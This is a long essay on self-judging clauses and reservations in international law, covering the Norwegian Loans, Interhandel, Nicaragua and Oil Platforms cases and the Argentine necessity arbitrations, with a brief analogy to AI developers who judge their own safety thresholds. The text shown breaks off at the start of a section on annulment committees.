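# Self-judging clauses in international law, and what they show about AI developers who judge their own safety thresholds

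## What a self-judging clause is, and who judges when there is no court

A self-judging clause is a treaty provision that lets a state decide for itself whether the conditions for relying on it exist. Such a clause usually contains the words "it considers" or something close. For example, a state may promise to keep its market open to another state, or to send evidence to a foreign prosecutor, but may refuse where it considers refusal necessary for its security. These clauses appear in treaties on trade, investment, extradition and legal assistance. Schill and Briese (2009), in *If the State Considers*, describe them as a safety valve that lets a government take on a binding duty and still keep a way out when something essential is at stake.

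A promise may be worth little if the party that made it decides when it applies. An old legal maxim says that nobody may be judge in their own case. In 1925 the Council of the League of Nations had to decide whether the Mosul area should go to Turkey or to Iraq, and the League's covenant had no rule on whether the disputing states' own votes counted. The Permanent Court of International Justice, forerunner of today's International Court of Justice (ICJ), applied the maxim and held that they did not. But as Guggenheim (1953) pointed out in *What Is Positive International Law?*, the ruling presupposed that the Council was acting as a kind of arbitrator. Most disagreements between states about their treaties never reach an arbitrator.

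### Each state reads its own obligations

That situation is usually called auto-interpretation, and the usual reference is the jurist Leo Gross's 1953 essay *States as Organs of International Law and the Problem of Autointerpretation*. Nollkaemper's *Grounds for the Application of International Rules of Interpretation in National Courts* (2016) summarizes Gross's point that national organs interpret the law and apply it to the facts when no central body has authority to do so. Duncan Hollis's *Art and Auto-Interpretation of Treaties* (Opinio Juris, 2009) adds the other half of Gross's theory, which is that every state may interpret a treaty for itself, so their readings can conflict indefinitely unless the parties agree on one or let a tribunal decide.

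A dispute between France and the United States shows how this works. Under a 1946 agreement and a later exchange of notes, American airlines could fly from the US west coast to Paris via London. In 1978 Pan American wanted to move its passengers to a smaller plane in London. The agreement covered changes of plane in France or the United States but not in a third country. France read this omission as prohibiting the change, which the United States believed was allowed. The two governments had apparently never discussed the question in more than thirty years. In early May France refused to let the passengers off in Paris. Within a week the United States had proposed arbitration and begun the procedure for barring French flights to the west coast via Montreal.

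In the Arbitral Tribunal's *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978), the arbitrators held unanimously that the United States had the right to act as it did. They reasoned that, unless a particular treaty provides otherwise, "each State establishes for itself its legal situation vis-à-vis other States" (full text in the United Nations' *Case Concerning Air Service Agreement*). A state that believes another has broken an obligation may therefore respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, if they bear some proportion to the alleged breach. The arbitrators admitted that they could judge this proportion only very roughly. On the change of planes itself, each government had acted on its own reading of the treaty. The arbitrators rejected both readings as too extreme and, by two votes to one, allowed the change provided that the flight remained one continuous service.

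The three arbitrators could decide this only because France and the United States had signed an agreement putting two questions to them. One of them, Paul Reuter, observed that the real dispute was wider than those questions and that a tribunal of this kind has to keep to what the parties ask. The ICJ, too, can hear a case between states only if both have consented, either in advance or for that case. According to the United Nations text, once a tribunal can order interim protection, states lose the right to start countermeasures to the extent that the tribunal can achieve the same ends. Until then, this kind of self-help suits some states better than others. According to a note to the Arbitral Tribunal's award, when the UN's International Law Commission was drafting its 2001 articles on state responsibility, many members from developing countries feared that countermeasures would let powerful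 states pressure weaker ones with no real prospect of reciprocity.

Neither France nor the United States was bound by the other's reading. The rules on treaty interpretation set out in detail how to interpret a treaty, but not whose interpretation carries what weight. *A Quiet Revolution in the Making?* (Zarbiyev 2023) treats this gap as central to the subject. The closest thing to a rule on this is a 1923 remark by the Permanent Court that only a body with power to modify or suppress a legal rule can interpret it authoritatively. As Zarbiyev notes, the Court was discussing a conference's interpretation of its own earlier decision, not a treaty, but the reasoning extends to treaties fairly easily. Since one party cannot rewrite a treaty alone, it should not be able to fix the treaty's meaning alone.

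Even a court ruling may not settle what the law requires. The ICJ and the US Supreme Court disagreed about what remedy a state owes when it fails to tell a foreign detainee about the right to contact a consulate. According to Hollis, the Supreme Court continued to prefer its own reading for everyone except the Mexican nationals named in the ICJ's judgment.

Under a self-judging clause, by contrast, the other parties agree in advance to be bound, at least to some degree, by one state's reading. Under plain auto-interpretation, a state that thinks its partner's excuse is bogus can treat the partner as in breach and retaliate. Retaliation is much harder to justify if the state has signed a clause leaving the excuse to the partner's judgment, so the clause matters even when no court will ever hear the dispute.

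### The four parts of an exception

Suppose two states sign a contract-like treaty for the supply of gas, and it contains this invented clause:

> In time of war or other emergency, a party may suspend deliveries
> where it considers this necessary to protect its essential security interests.

The trigger is "war or other emergency", the circumstance that must exist before anyone can use the exception. The protected interest is "essential security interests". The necessity judgment is the decision that stopping the gas is needed to protect that interest. The two lines don't establish who has the final word on whether the seller validly invoked the clause.

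The words "it considers" plainly cover the necessity judgment. They probably do not cover the trigger, so an outsider could check whether there was a war. It is less clear whether they let the seller define its own security interests, since that phrase is part of what the seller considers. If "it considers" were removed, an arbitrator could decide necessity like any other question. If the clause instead said "where a party considers that an emergency exists", the seller would judge the trigger as well. Neither change settles who has the final word, because naming who makes a decision does not rule out someone else reviewing it later. Schill and Briese build this into their definition, in which the state keeps the power to interpret the clause "in full or in part".

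### What the words could do to a tribunal

Say the gas treaty also provides for arbitration, the buyer sues, and the seller invokes the clause. On the most drastic view, this removes the tribunal's jurisdiction, so the arbitrators have no power to decide the matter or even to ask whether the seller was honest. A slightly different argument is that the tribunal has jurisdiction over the dispute but this issue is non-justiciable, typically because there are no legal criteria for deciding what a state's security requires. The arbitrators could then rule on, say, short deliveries from before the emergency, but would have to accept the invocation. Or the clause may only lower the standard of review to good faith. The arbitrators then hear the defence in the ordinary way, but ask only whether the seller honestly thought the suspension was necessary and used the clause for its intended purpose.

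It makes little difference to a seller with a weak excuse whether a self-judging clause removes the court's jurisdiction or makes the issue non-justiciable. Even the most lenient good-faith review does make a difference, because the seller has to give reasons to somebody who can reject them. Schill and Briese argue that self-judging clauses generally lead to good-faith review and do not normally remove jurisdiction. By their own account, they had rather little authority to rely on in 2009: passing references in older cases, a group of arbitrations against Argentina and one recent ICJ judgment. More case law supports their argument now, though not every government accepts it.

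### Where good faith comes from

The duty of good faith has two sources, one of which is the law of treaties. Article 26 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties between states, requires parties to perform every treaty in force in good faith. Article 31 requires them to interpret it in good faith too, according to the ordinary meaning of its terms, in context and in the light of its object and purpose. An exception is part of the treaty, so a state that invokes one is still performing the treaty and must do so in good faith. For example, the gas seller could not interpret "emergency" to include a slump in prices.

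The other root is the idea that discretion is given for a purpose. French administrative law uses the term *détournement de pouvoir* for using a public power for a purpose other than its own. Taylor (1973), in *The Content of the Rule Against Abuse of Rights in International Law*, proposed that the old and notoriously vague doctrine of "abuse of rights" between states was really about abuse of discretion, and that English administrative law could supply its content. The English cases suggested four tests, ordered roughly from least to most strict: bad faith, improper purpose, irrelevant considerations (or relevant ones left out), and unreasonableness. A seller that knows it has no security problem fails the test of bad faith. One that has a real problem but cuts the gas to force up the price fails the test of improper purpose. An honest government that misjudges the danger passes both, and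 might be caught only if the arbitrators were willing to apply a stricter test.

Judges have a decent reason for reviewing these decisions only lightly. In a 1934 case that Taylor discusses, the Permanent Court had to consider whether an Ottoman decree was "expedient", as the Ottoman constitution required, and held that only the government knew enough about the political situation to decide. The same could be said of most security decisions. A test of purpose also has limits. Taylor gives the example of a state deciding whether to take up a citizen's claim against a foreign government. That power has no purpose except the good of the state, so no reason for using it can be improper. Protecting "essential security interests" is a more specific purpose, though still a very broad one.

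### Implicit, explicit and reinforced self-judgment

Implicit self-judgment is the claim that a subject is so sensitive that only the state may judge it, whatever the treaty says. Lawyers commonly read the exclusion of disputes over "vital interests" in early arbitration treaties this way. The ICJ and investment tribunals have since required express words, such as "it considers". Schill and Briese explain that a state that signs a treaty undertakes to cooperate, so one cannot presume that it kept a unilateral right to stop. Explicit self-judgment puts the discretion into the text, as in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the security exception in world trade law. Reinforced self-judgment also instructs the tribunal. A footnote in the 2006 trade agreement between the United States and Peru provides that if a party invokes the security exception in arbitration, the tribunal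 "shall find that the exception applies". India has used annexes and joint notes that declare such security decisions non-justiciable.

Eichberger's doctoral thesis, *Self-Judgment in International Law*, describes these developments as a long contest between courts and states. International courts established a presumption against implicit self-judgment, and states responded with more explicit language. Courts then subjected that language to good-faith review, and some states answered with reinforced clauses. Eichberger warns that if judges do not apply good-faith review deferentially, more governments will remove the courts' role from their treaties altogether.

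This describes the trend convincingly but explains its causes a bit too neatly. India attached reinforcing text to an agreement with Singapore in 2005, and the Peru agreement followed a year later, but the ICJ first reviewed the use of an explicit clause for good faith only in 2008, and a WTO panel only in 2019. The drafters could have been reacting to the investment tribunals, which began rejecting Argentina's claims of implicit self-judgment in 2005, or they could just have been spelling out what they had always taken "it considers" to mean. Not every state pushed back, either. Some recent investment treaties forbid arbitrary use of the security exception, which is close to what good-faith review already requires.

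A reinforced clause does not obviously remove the duty of good faith. Taylor's distinction between a power without legal limits and a power whose limits nobody is in a position to enforce through review applies here. A state that invoked the Peru footnote dishonestly would arguably still be breaking the treaty, but the arbitrators would have to find in its favour. The other party would again have only its own opinion and whatever pressure it could apply. AI developers' safety frameworks raise the same question, because a company that promises precautions once a model becomes dangerous enough usually also decides whether the model has reached that point.

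## Norwegian Loans: can a state accept a court's jurisdiction and decide for itself what is excluded?

The self-judging clauses discussed so far are parts of treaties, and they excuse a state from one of its duties. A state can also use self-judging words when it agrees that other states may sue it. It accepts a court's jurisdiction but reserves the right to decide which disputes are excluded. This is called a self-judging reservation, and in 1957 one ICJ judge concluded that a state that makes one has promised nothing.

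### Optional acceptance and reciprocity

States can accept the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance under Article 36(2) of its Statute, known as the Optional Clause, by filing a declaration that covers legal disputes with any other state "accepting the same obligation". Many declarations contain exclusions, and because the obligation has to be the same on both sides, a defendant can rely on its opponent's exclusions as well as its own. If one state excludes fishing disputes and another excludes nothing, neither can sue the other over fishing.

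The declaration that the United States filed in August 1946 excluded disputes over matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of the United States "as determined by the United States of America". Without that last phrase, the Court would have decided what was domestic. Senator Tom Connally proposed the phrase and the Senate adopted it by 51 votes to 12, so lawyers usually call the exclusion the Connally reservation. France used much the same formula in 1949, excluding matters essentially within the national jurisdiction "as understood by the Government of the French Republic".

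### France meets its own reservation

France was the first to suffer from it. In the International Court of Justice's *Case of Certain Norwegian Loans* (1957), France sued Norway over bonds that Norway and two state-backed Norwegian banks had sold in France and elsewhere between 1885 and 1909. France said the bonds promised payment in gold value. Norway had stopped exchanging its banknotes for gold in 1914, resumed twice, and stopped again in 1931. A Norwegian law of 1923 also let debtors postpone payment to creditors who refused banknotes. France first protested in 1925. Over the next thirty years the two governments discussed a commission of experts, arbitration and the ICJ, but Norway refused them all. It said the bondholders should go to the Norwegian courts, which they never did. France brought the case under the Optional Clause in July 1955.

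Norway's own declaration contained no exclusion for domestic matters. Norway mainly argued that Norwegian law governed the loans, so an international court had nothing to decide. It added that it would rely on the French reservation if "there should still be some doubt" about that.

The Court went directly to Norway's fallback argument, which it considered more direct and conclusive. It had jurisdiction only where the two states' declarations overlapped, and France's was narrower. Norway could therefore exclude any dispute that it understood to be essentially domestic. The judges held by twelve votes to three that they had no jurisdiction, without examining whether a thirty-year diplomatic dispute over foreign bondholders was really a domestic matter.

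The Court also did not consider whether a state may make such a reservation. Neither government had questioned the reservation's validity, so the Court applied it "as it stands and as the Parties recognize it", expressly without prejudging the point. Their silence was predictable, because France could hardly attack its own declaration and Norway was relying on the reservation to defeat the Court's jurisdiction.

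### Who settles the Court's jurisdiction?

Hersch Lauterpacht, the British judge, agreed that the Court could not hear the case but thought the majority had relied on a text with no legal force. In the *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Hersch Lauterpacht*, he called the French formula an "automatic reservation", because once a government invoked it the Court could only note that it had done so. Neither side had objected, but he argued that a court needs a valid text and that the parties' silence cannot supply one.

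Lauterpacht's argument begins with Article 36(6) of the Statute, under which the Court settles any dispute about whether it has jurisdiction. The French reservation would give that decision to the French government. He thought this no more acceptable than a declaration requiring secret hearings or barring judges of certain nationalities. The Court can act only under its Statute, so it cannot apply a condition that contradicts it.

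France said the loans raised a question of international law, and Norway said they did not. That was a dispute about jurisdiction, and Norway decided it. One could reply that the Court still decides, since it rules that it lacks jurisdiction because the defendant has invoked the reservation. One could also reply that nothing remains in dispute, since nobody doubts that the defendant invoked it. Lauterpacht dismissed both replies as wordplay, and I think he was right.

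A better reply is that states may consent as narrowly as they like. France could lawfully have excluded all currency disputes or filed no declaration at all. Lauterpacht agreed that a state may give the Court almost no jurisdiction, but insisted that the Court must decide whether a dispute falls within whatever jurisdiction it has been given. He added in the later Interhandel case (*Dissenting Opinion of Sir Hersch Lauterpacht*, 1959) that a person free to join an association still cannot join on terms that contradict its rules.

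A state can refuse a court's jurisdiction entirely, but it cannot accept jurisdiction and reserve the right to decide for itself what is excluded. The difference is mostly one of timing. A state that names its exclusions in advance is bound by them once another state sues, while a state with a self-judging reservation can look at the claim before deciding whether it had agreed to answer it. As Lauterpacht said, jurisdiction that depends on the defendant's decision at that stage is not compulsory in any useful sense. I think his argument on Article 36(6) is very hard to answer.

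### Is it an obligation at all?

Lauterpacht also argued that a party has not undertaken a legal obligation if it alone determines whether it has an obligation and how far that obligation extends. This argument would hold even if the Statute contained no Article 36(6). He regarded the principle as common sense, but also found it in national contract law. Under the French Civil Code, for example, an obligation is void if it depends on a condition that lies purely within the debtor's will. In his view, a declaration that let the state decide for itself what was excluded was a statement of political purpose that a court could not enforce.

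France had reserved only domestic matters, but Lauterpacht argued that these covered almost everything. Governments had described tariffs, immigration and the treatment of foreigners as essentially domestic, and most acts that lead to international claims take place on a state's own territory. Even a dispute over territory might count as domestic. In 1955 Argentina said that one reason it would not take its Antarctic dispute with Britain to the Court was that Britain had excluded matters within its own exclusive jurisdiction.

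The more serious objection is that good faith limits what a state can exclude. Norway itself had pleaded that if a government invoked the reservation in a case that was manifestly not domestic, this would be an abuse of right and the Court could proceed anyway. The French judge, Basdevant (1957), accepted this statement in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Basdevant*. Norway had argued at length that the loans were a matter of Norwegian law, and he could not believe that it meant to persuade the Court of this and then add that the Court's opinion was irrelevant. He concluded that the judges should have examined the character of the dispute for themselves. He also pointed to a 1928 treaty, binding on both countries, under which the Court would decide what counted as domestic, and argued that France's later declaration could not take away access to the Court under that treaty. The majority had set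 the treaty aside because France had not based its application on it.

Lauterpacht had defended the good-faith limit in a 1953 report to the International Law Commission, but he now abandoned it. The states that made these reservations accepted a duty to use them honestly, he said, but kept the right to judge for themselves whether they had done so. A duty of good faith has legal meaning only where someone impartial can find that a party has broken it. The term "domestic matter" was also so elastic that bad faith would be almost impossible to show without trying the whole case.

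Lauterpacht's claim about impartial review looks too strong, because a duty can bind a state even if no tribunal may enforce it, as with the Peru footnote. He saw the difficulty and replied that an ordinary treaty at least defines what each party owes, and neither party has to accept the other's reading. That difference is real, but it makes his conclusion depend on how vague the reserved subject is. He more or less conceded this in 1959. If a government reserved matters arising in hostilities "as determined by" itself, and then invoked the reservation over an event in undisturbed peacetime, he thought a court might be able to review the decision. So the self-judging words were fatal only when combined with a subject that could cover nearly everything. The ICJ's later acceptance of good-faith review for self-judging treaty clauses fits this weaker version of his argument better than the stronger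 one.

### Can the self-judging words be struck out?

If the reservation is invalid, a court might delete "as understood by the Government of the French Republic" and keep the rest. France's declaration would still exclude domestic matters, but the Court would decide which matters those were. Lauterpacht accepted that courts often save a document by deleting an invalid part, provided that part is not essential to it. He also noted the awkward result that deleting the words would have helped France, which had written them, and deprived Norway of its defence, but he did not treat this as decisive.

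His decisive reason was that governments would not have accepted the Court's jurisdiction without those words. India and South Africa had cancelled earlier declarations to insert them. In France, the rapporteur of the parliamentary foreign affairs committee had said that the reservation safeguarded French sovereignty "in all spheres and in all circumstances". Deleting the words and holding the state to the rest would bind it to something it had refused to sign, so in his view the whole acceptance was invalid.

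The evidence that the United States would not have accepted the Court's jurisdiction without the self-judging words is overwhelming. In his 1959 opinion, Lauterpacht traced its insistence on keeping such control back to 1897, when the Senate rejected an arbitration treaty with Britain despite the treaty's elaborate safeguards. Between 1928 and 1931 the United States concluded nearly thirty arbitration treaties, each requiring the Senate's consent before any particular dispute could go to arbitration. In 1946 the senators debated at length whether Connally's words were compatible with the Statute, and adopted them anyway. The evidence for France is weaker, and a judge could reasonably have reached the opposite conclusion. In Interhandel, Lauterpacht's colleagues President Klaestad and Judge Armand-Ugon reached it even for the United States, and would have disregarded the self-judging words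 and kept the rest of the declaration.

Lauterpacht knew that his conclusion put other states' declarations at risk. By his count, the United States, Mexico, Pakistan, India, South Africa and Liberia had similar reservations, and Britain had just excluded questions that in its own opinion affected its national security. He regretted that these governments had not had a chance to address the Court.

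### The United States argues both sides

Switzerland sued the United States in October 1957, three months after the Norwegian Loans judgment. According to the International Court of Justice's *Interhandel Case (Preliminary Objections)*, it wanted the United States to return the assets of a Swiss company, Interhandel. The United States had seized these assets, shares in the American corporation General Aniline & Film, as enemy property. This time the state that had written the reservation was the defendant, so Switzerland had good reason to challenge the reservation. Switzerland argued that such reservations were incompatible with the Statute, although Spender observed in *Separate Opinion of Sir Percy Spender* that its final submissions moved somewhat away from this argument.

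The United States invoked the reservation only against claims about the sale of the shares, not about their original seizure. It also called the objection "somewhat moot", because American law prohibited a sale while the company's case was before the American courts. This allowed ten judges to find it unnecessary to rule on the reservation, and a majority of nine dismissed the Swiss application because Interhandel had not exhausted its remedies in the United States. Lauterpacht protested that the Court could not properly postpone the question, because a judgment ordering the return of the shares might be worthless if the United States remained free to sell them whatever the Court decided.

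The other American case concerned an Israeli airliner that Bulgarian fighters shot down on 27 July 1955 after it strayed over Bulgaria. Everyone on board was killed, including nine Americans. Bulgaria expressed regret, admitted that its air defences had been hasty and said it was prepared to compensate the families. Two years later it denied responsibility and offered each family 56,000 leva, about $8,300 at the official rate, as a gesture. The United States, which had claimed $257,875 in total, sued in October 1957. Bulgaria invoked the Connally reservation by reciprocity, arguing that it could determine for itself that the destruction of the airliner was a Bulgarian domestic matter.

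The United States replied in *Observations of U.S.A* (International Court of Justice) with a full defence of good-faith review. It argued that the reservation did not allow any state "to make an arbitrary determination, in bad faith". It said the deaths were plainly an international matter, and that Bulgaria had treated them as one for two years by negotiating and making promises. It also quoted the reservation's author, who had told the Senate he did not believe his country would use it as a pretext, and cited its own restraint in Interhandel.

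Three months later the United States withdrew this argument. In a letter of 13 May 1960, printed in the International Court of Justice's *Correspondence*, the American agent explained that the argument required the Court to have jurisdiction to decide whether a determination was arbitrary. On further study, the United States had concluded that the Court had no such power. A determination was an absolute bar "irrespective of the propriety or arbitrariness of the determination", and under Norwegian Loans Bulgaria had the same right to make one. The agent added that American policy was never to make arbitrary determinations, but that this did not affect the reservation's legal scope. On 30 May, two days before the hearings were due to open, the Court removed the case from its list.

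The United States probably gave up its claim partly to protect its own freedom from review, since a victory over Bulgaria would have given the Court a power to use against Washington later. But the claim was also weaker than it looked. A year earlier, in Israel's case over the same airliner, the Court had held that Bulgaria's acceptance of jurisdiction had lapsed. The United States was asking the judges to reverse themselves, so it may have given up rather little.

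### What the reservation costs, and who still has one

A state with a self-judging reservation gives every state it sues the same way to avoid the Court's jurisdiction. Lauterpacht called this the only legal sanction for making such a reservation, though he questioned whether "sanction" was the right word for the result of a lawful act. The United States could vouch for its own good faith but not for that of every possible defendant. He also worried about the effect on other states, since Norway had accepted the Court's jurisdiction without excluding domestic matters and still ended up using such a reservation.

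The reservation is a disadvantage only to states that want to sue. A government that mainly wants to avoid being a defendant loses little by it, which may be why the reservation has not disappeared. France dropped the self-judging words in 1959, and India and Pakistan soon did the same. South Africa later withdrew its declaration, as did the United States in the 1980s. Five of the more than seventy declarations in force still contain such a reservation. Liberia and Mexico are the only states on Lauterpacht's 1957 list that still have one, while Sudan, Malawi and the Philippines adopted theirs after Norwegian Loans had made the disadvantage clear.

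The Court has never decided whether these reservations are valid, or whether an invalid one also invalidates the declaration that contains it. Lauterpacht believed that Norwegian Loans had ruled out good-faith review in practice, because the judges accepted Norway's word without examining it, but the Court did not discuss the question and has not ruled on it since. For the Court to rule, a state would probably have to sue one of the five states that still have such a reservation, have the reservation invoked against it on a point the Court could not avoid deciding, and maintain its challenge until the case ended.

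## Nicaragua and Argentina: necessity judged by the court when the treaty does not say "it considers"

Many security exceptions contain no self-judging words. Governments have argued that these clauses still implicitly give them the final decision, but the ICJ rejected that argument in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States.

The United States was supporting the contras, armed groups fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Between September 1983 and April 1984 it also attacked Nicaraguan ports, oil installations and a naval base, and laid mines in or near the ports without warning shipping. On 1 May 1985 it banned trade with Nicaragua. Part of Nicaragua's case rested on a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries, which guaranteed freedom of trade and navigation. Article XXI allowed a party to take measures "necessary to protect its essential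 security interests". The United States disputed the Court's jurisdiction without invoking the Connally reservation, which was still in force. After losing on jurisdiction, it took no part in the rest of the case.

### The missing verb

In *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, the International Court of Justice gave two reasons why it could decide whether the American measures were necessary. The 1956 treaty gave it jurisdiction over any dispute about the treaty's interpretation or application, including disputes about Article XXI. The court also noted that Article XXI said only "necessary", whereas the security exception in GATT covers action that a government "considers necessary" for its essential security interests.

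The argument from jurisdiction would apply equally to a self-judging clause, since that is also part of its treaty. It establishes that a court may hear the dispute, but not how closely the court may examine a government's decision, so that point has to rest on the comparison with GATT. The omission of GATT's wording is fairly good evidence of what the parties meant here, although such differences between treaties often are not. The GATT text dated from 1947, American officials had helped to write it, and both countries had joined GATT by 1956, so they knew of a formula that would have let each government judge necessity for itself and did not use it.

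The judges then set a two-part test. The risk to the security interests had to be reasonable, and the measures had to be "not merely useful but 'necessary'". They thought the mining and the attacks could not possibly meet this test. A measure has to be necessary when a state takes it, and the US president did not formally find Nicaragua to be an extraordinary threat until 1 May 1985.

The embargo was a harder question, since it came with that finding and was an economic measure of the kind the treaty dealt with. The Court found too little evidence that the embargo was necessary. Nicaragua's policies had been the same for four years, and the United States had criticized them throughout, so the judges could not see how those policies had become a threat to essential security in May 1985. The United States could have ended the treaty lawfully with a year's notice, but it imposed the embargo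 on the day it gave notice. The Court held, by twelve votes to three, that the attacks and the embargo breached the treaty's guarantee of free commerce.

The court's reasoning on the embargo is not conclusive. A government may put up with a hostile policy for years and then reasonably decide that it no longer can. The only party that could have explained the timing did not appear before the court to do so. The judges also wrote that necessity was not "purely" a question for the state's own judgment, which leaves open how much weight that judgment should get.

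### The same clause in two cases with Iran

A 1955 treaty between the United States and Iran contained an almost identical exception. In October 1987, after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker off Kuwait, the US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf. It attacked others in April 1988 after a mine damaged one of its warships. The United States argued that it had believed in good faith that the attacks were necessary, and that the judges should allow it "a measure of discretion".

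The International Court of Justice (2003) repeated the Nicaragua rule but did not decide whether the treaty allowed such discretion. The United States had justified the attacks as self-defence, for which the test of necessity is strict and objective whatever a commercial treaty may allow. The judges were not persuaded that the attacks met this test. The United States had often complained to Iran about minelaying but never about military activity on the platforms, and its forces had hit one of them as a "target of opportunity" outside the original plan. As Bekker (2003) reported in *U.S. attacks on Iranian oil platforms were not justifiable as self defence*, the Court still rejected Iran's claim by fourteen votes to two, holding that the attacks had not violated the treaty because they had not harmed the freedom of commerce it protected.

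The question of discretion came up again in the International Court of Justice's *Certain Iranian Assets* (2023). A 2012 American executive order had frozen the assets of Iran's government and financial institutions. By then both governments accepted that the clause was not self-judging, but the United States argued that it still left wide discretion to a state acting in good faith. The judges held that the United States had to prove necessity and that, even if it had some margin of discretion, they could not rely on its assertions alone. The order cited Iranian banking practices and money laundering, and did not mention security. The judges contrasted the clause with one in a treaty between France and Djibouti, where the verb "consider" gave the state a wider margin.

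The Court has not always distinguished the two kinds of clause. In his separate opinion, Judge Iwasawa (2023) pointed out that the 2003 judgment described the Iranian treaty as covering measures that a party "considers to be 'necessary'", though the treaty does not contain those words. He concluded that every security exception gives the state some discretion, and that including the word "considers" makes the discretion explicit and the court's review lighter. His view fits the judgments better than a sharp division between clauses that the state judges and clauses that the court judges.

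### Necessity without any clause

A state whose treaty contains no exception can still plead customary necessity, a defence in general international law. The standard statement of it is Article 25 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The article, which Kapasi quotes in full in *Climate Change as a Security Interest*, allows the defence only if all of these conditions hold:

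- The state is protecting an essential interest.
- A grave and imminent peril threatens that interest.
- Breaking the obligation is the only way to protect it.
- The breach does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.
- The obligation itself does not exclude the defence.
- The state has not contributed to the situation of necessity.

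None of these conditions depends on what the state considers. The ICJ confirmed this in 1997 in the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros case, using an earlier draft with much the same conditions. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on its part, saying the project endangered Budapest's drinking water and the groundwater and wildlife further upstream. It pleaded "ecological necessity" against Slovakia, which had inherited the dispute. The court held that a state invoking necessity is "not the sole judge" of whether the conditions are met.

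The judges accepted that the environment was an essential interest of Hungary, but not that the peril was grave and imminent. They said that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but in 1989 the damage Hungary feared was still uncertain. They also found that stopping work was not the only way to prevent it. For example, Hungary could have treated the river water or added gravel to the riverbed to limit erosion, even if this cost more. It could also have kept negotiating over changes to the project.

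Hungary's own conduct would have defeated the plea in any case. It had signed the treaty with some knowledge of the environmental risks, and as late as February 1989 it had agreed to speed up the work. The Court did not find that the treaty excluded the defence, and it did not need to decide whether Hungary had seriously harmed an essential interest of Czechoslovakia.

These conditions are much harder to meet than those of a typical security exception, which requires only that a measure be necessary for security. A measure that falls within a treaty exception does not breach the treaty, whereas customary necessity excuses a breach, and the commission's articles leave open whether the state must still compensate for the loss it caused. Confusion between the two defences cost Argentina a lot of money.

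### Argentina's crisis

Until 2002 Argentine law fixed the peso at one US dollar. Foreign investors had bought into privatized gas companies on the understanding that tariffs would be calculated in dollars and rise with American producer prices. In December 2001, with the economy collapsing, the government froze bank deposits. Riots followed, and Argentina had five presidents in two weeks. In January 2002 Congress ended the fixed exchange rate, converted the gas tariffs into pesos at one to one, and stopped the adjustments. The peso then lost most of its value against the dollar, and so did the tariffs.

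Dozens of investors took Argentina to arbitration. Many of the American investors relied on a 1991 investment treaty between Argentina and the United States. Its Article XI permitted measures "necessary for the maintenance of public order" or for protecting essential security interests, again without the words "it considers". Argentina first argued that it alone could decide when an emergency required such measures, and later that arbitrators could review its decision only for good faith.

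Every tribunal that ruled on Argentina's argument that the clause was self-judging rejected it. The tribunal in the claim by CMS, an American gas company, reasoned that states which want a unilateral right to set aside their obligations say so expressly. The Enron tribunal added that self-judging clauses are so exceptional that there can be a presumption against finding one. The tribunal in the claim by LG&E, another energy company, said that even a self-judging clause would have been subject to good-faith review.

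The tribunals agreed that they had to decide necessity themselves, but they reached different conclusions. Sempra was another gas investor, and Continental Casualty owned an Argentine insurance company.

| Claimant | Date of award | Did necessity excuse Argentina? | Compensation, before interest | Annulment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMS | 12 May 2005 | No | $133.2 million | 2007: one finding annulled, compensation unchanged |
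| LG&E | 25 July 2007 (liability decided 3 October 2006) | Yes, from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003 | $57.4 million | None |
| Enron | 22 May 2007 | No | $106.2 million | 2010: findings on necessity and compensation annulled |
| Sempra | 28 September 2007 | No | $128.3 million | 2010: whole award annulled |
| Continental Casualty | 5 September 2008 | Yes, for almost all the measures | $2.8 million | 2011: both sides' requests rejected |

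In the CMS case, the arbitrators accepted that Argentina's crisis was severe, but not that it amounted to total economic and social collapse. They concluded that the government's measures were not the only way to respond, because economists disagreed about what else it could have done. They also found that Argentina's own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis.

The LG&E tribunal considered the same events and found that Argentina had been close to collapse, with about a quarter of the workforce unemployed and around half the population in poverty. It observed that a government may have several possible responses to an emergency, and excused Argentina for almost seventeen months, until the eve of the 2003 presidential election. LG&E received no compensation for that period. The tribunal expected LG&E to prove that Argentina had helped cause the crisis, and found that LG&E had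 not.

The legal test affected the outcomes more than the crisis or the choice of arbitrators did. Differences in who sat on the tribunals do not fully explain the different outcomes, since Francisco Rezek signed both the CMS award and the LG&E decision, and Albert Jan van den Berg signed both the LG&E decision and the Enron award.

### Two defences treated as one

The CMS, Enron and Sempra tribunals judged Argentina's defence under Article XI by the conditions for necessity in customary law. The treaty did not define "necessary" or "essential security interests", so the tribunals took the meaning of these terms from general international law. Argentina had to show that its measures were the only way to deal with the crisis and that it had not contributed to the crisis, although Article XI contains neither condition. This reading makes Article XI almost useless, because a state that can satisfy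 Article 25 already has a defence under customary law.

The tribunals had one respectable argument for reading customary necessity into the treaty. Treaty interpreters must take account of other relevant rules that apply between the parties, and in 2003 the ICJ used this principle to bring the law of self-defence into the Iranian treaty. But the law on the use of force prohibits certain acts, and the judges would not read a commercial treaty as permitting them. Customary necessity only excuses a state for breaking an obligation, so a state that does not qualify for it may still have a separate excuse under the treaty.

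The Continental Casualty tribunal treated the two separately. It took its meaning of "necessary" from trade law, where arbitrators ask whether a government had a reasonably available alternative that was more consistent with its obligations. It also allowed Argentina some room for its own assessment, which Iwasawa notes it called a "margin of appreciation". The tribunal found the deposit freeze, the devaluation and the conversion of dollar assets into pesos necessary, but not a restructuring of treasury bills in late 2004, when the worst of the crisis was over. Continental Casualty had claimed more than $110 million and received $2.8 million.

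### What the annulment committees did

These arbitrations took place under the World Bank's investment dispute system, which has no appeals. A separate committee of three can annul an award only for serious defects, such as a tribunal manifestly exceeding its powers or failing to give reasons, and not for an ordinary error of law.

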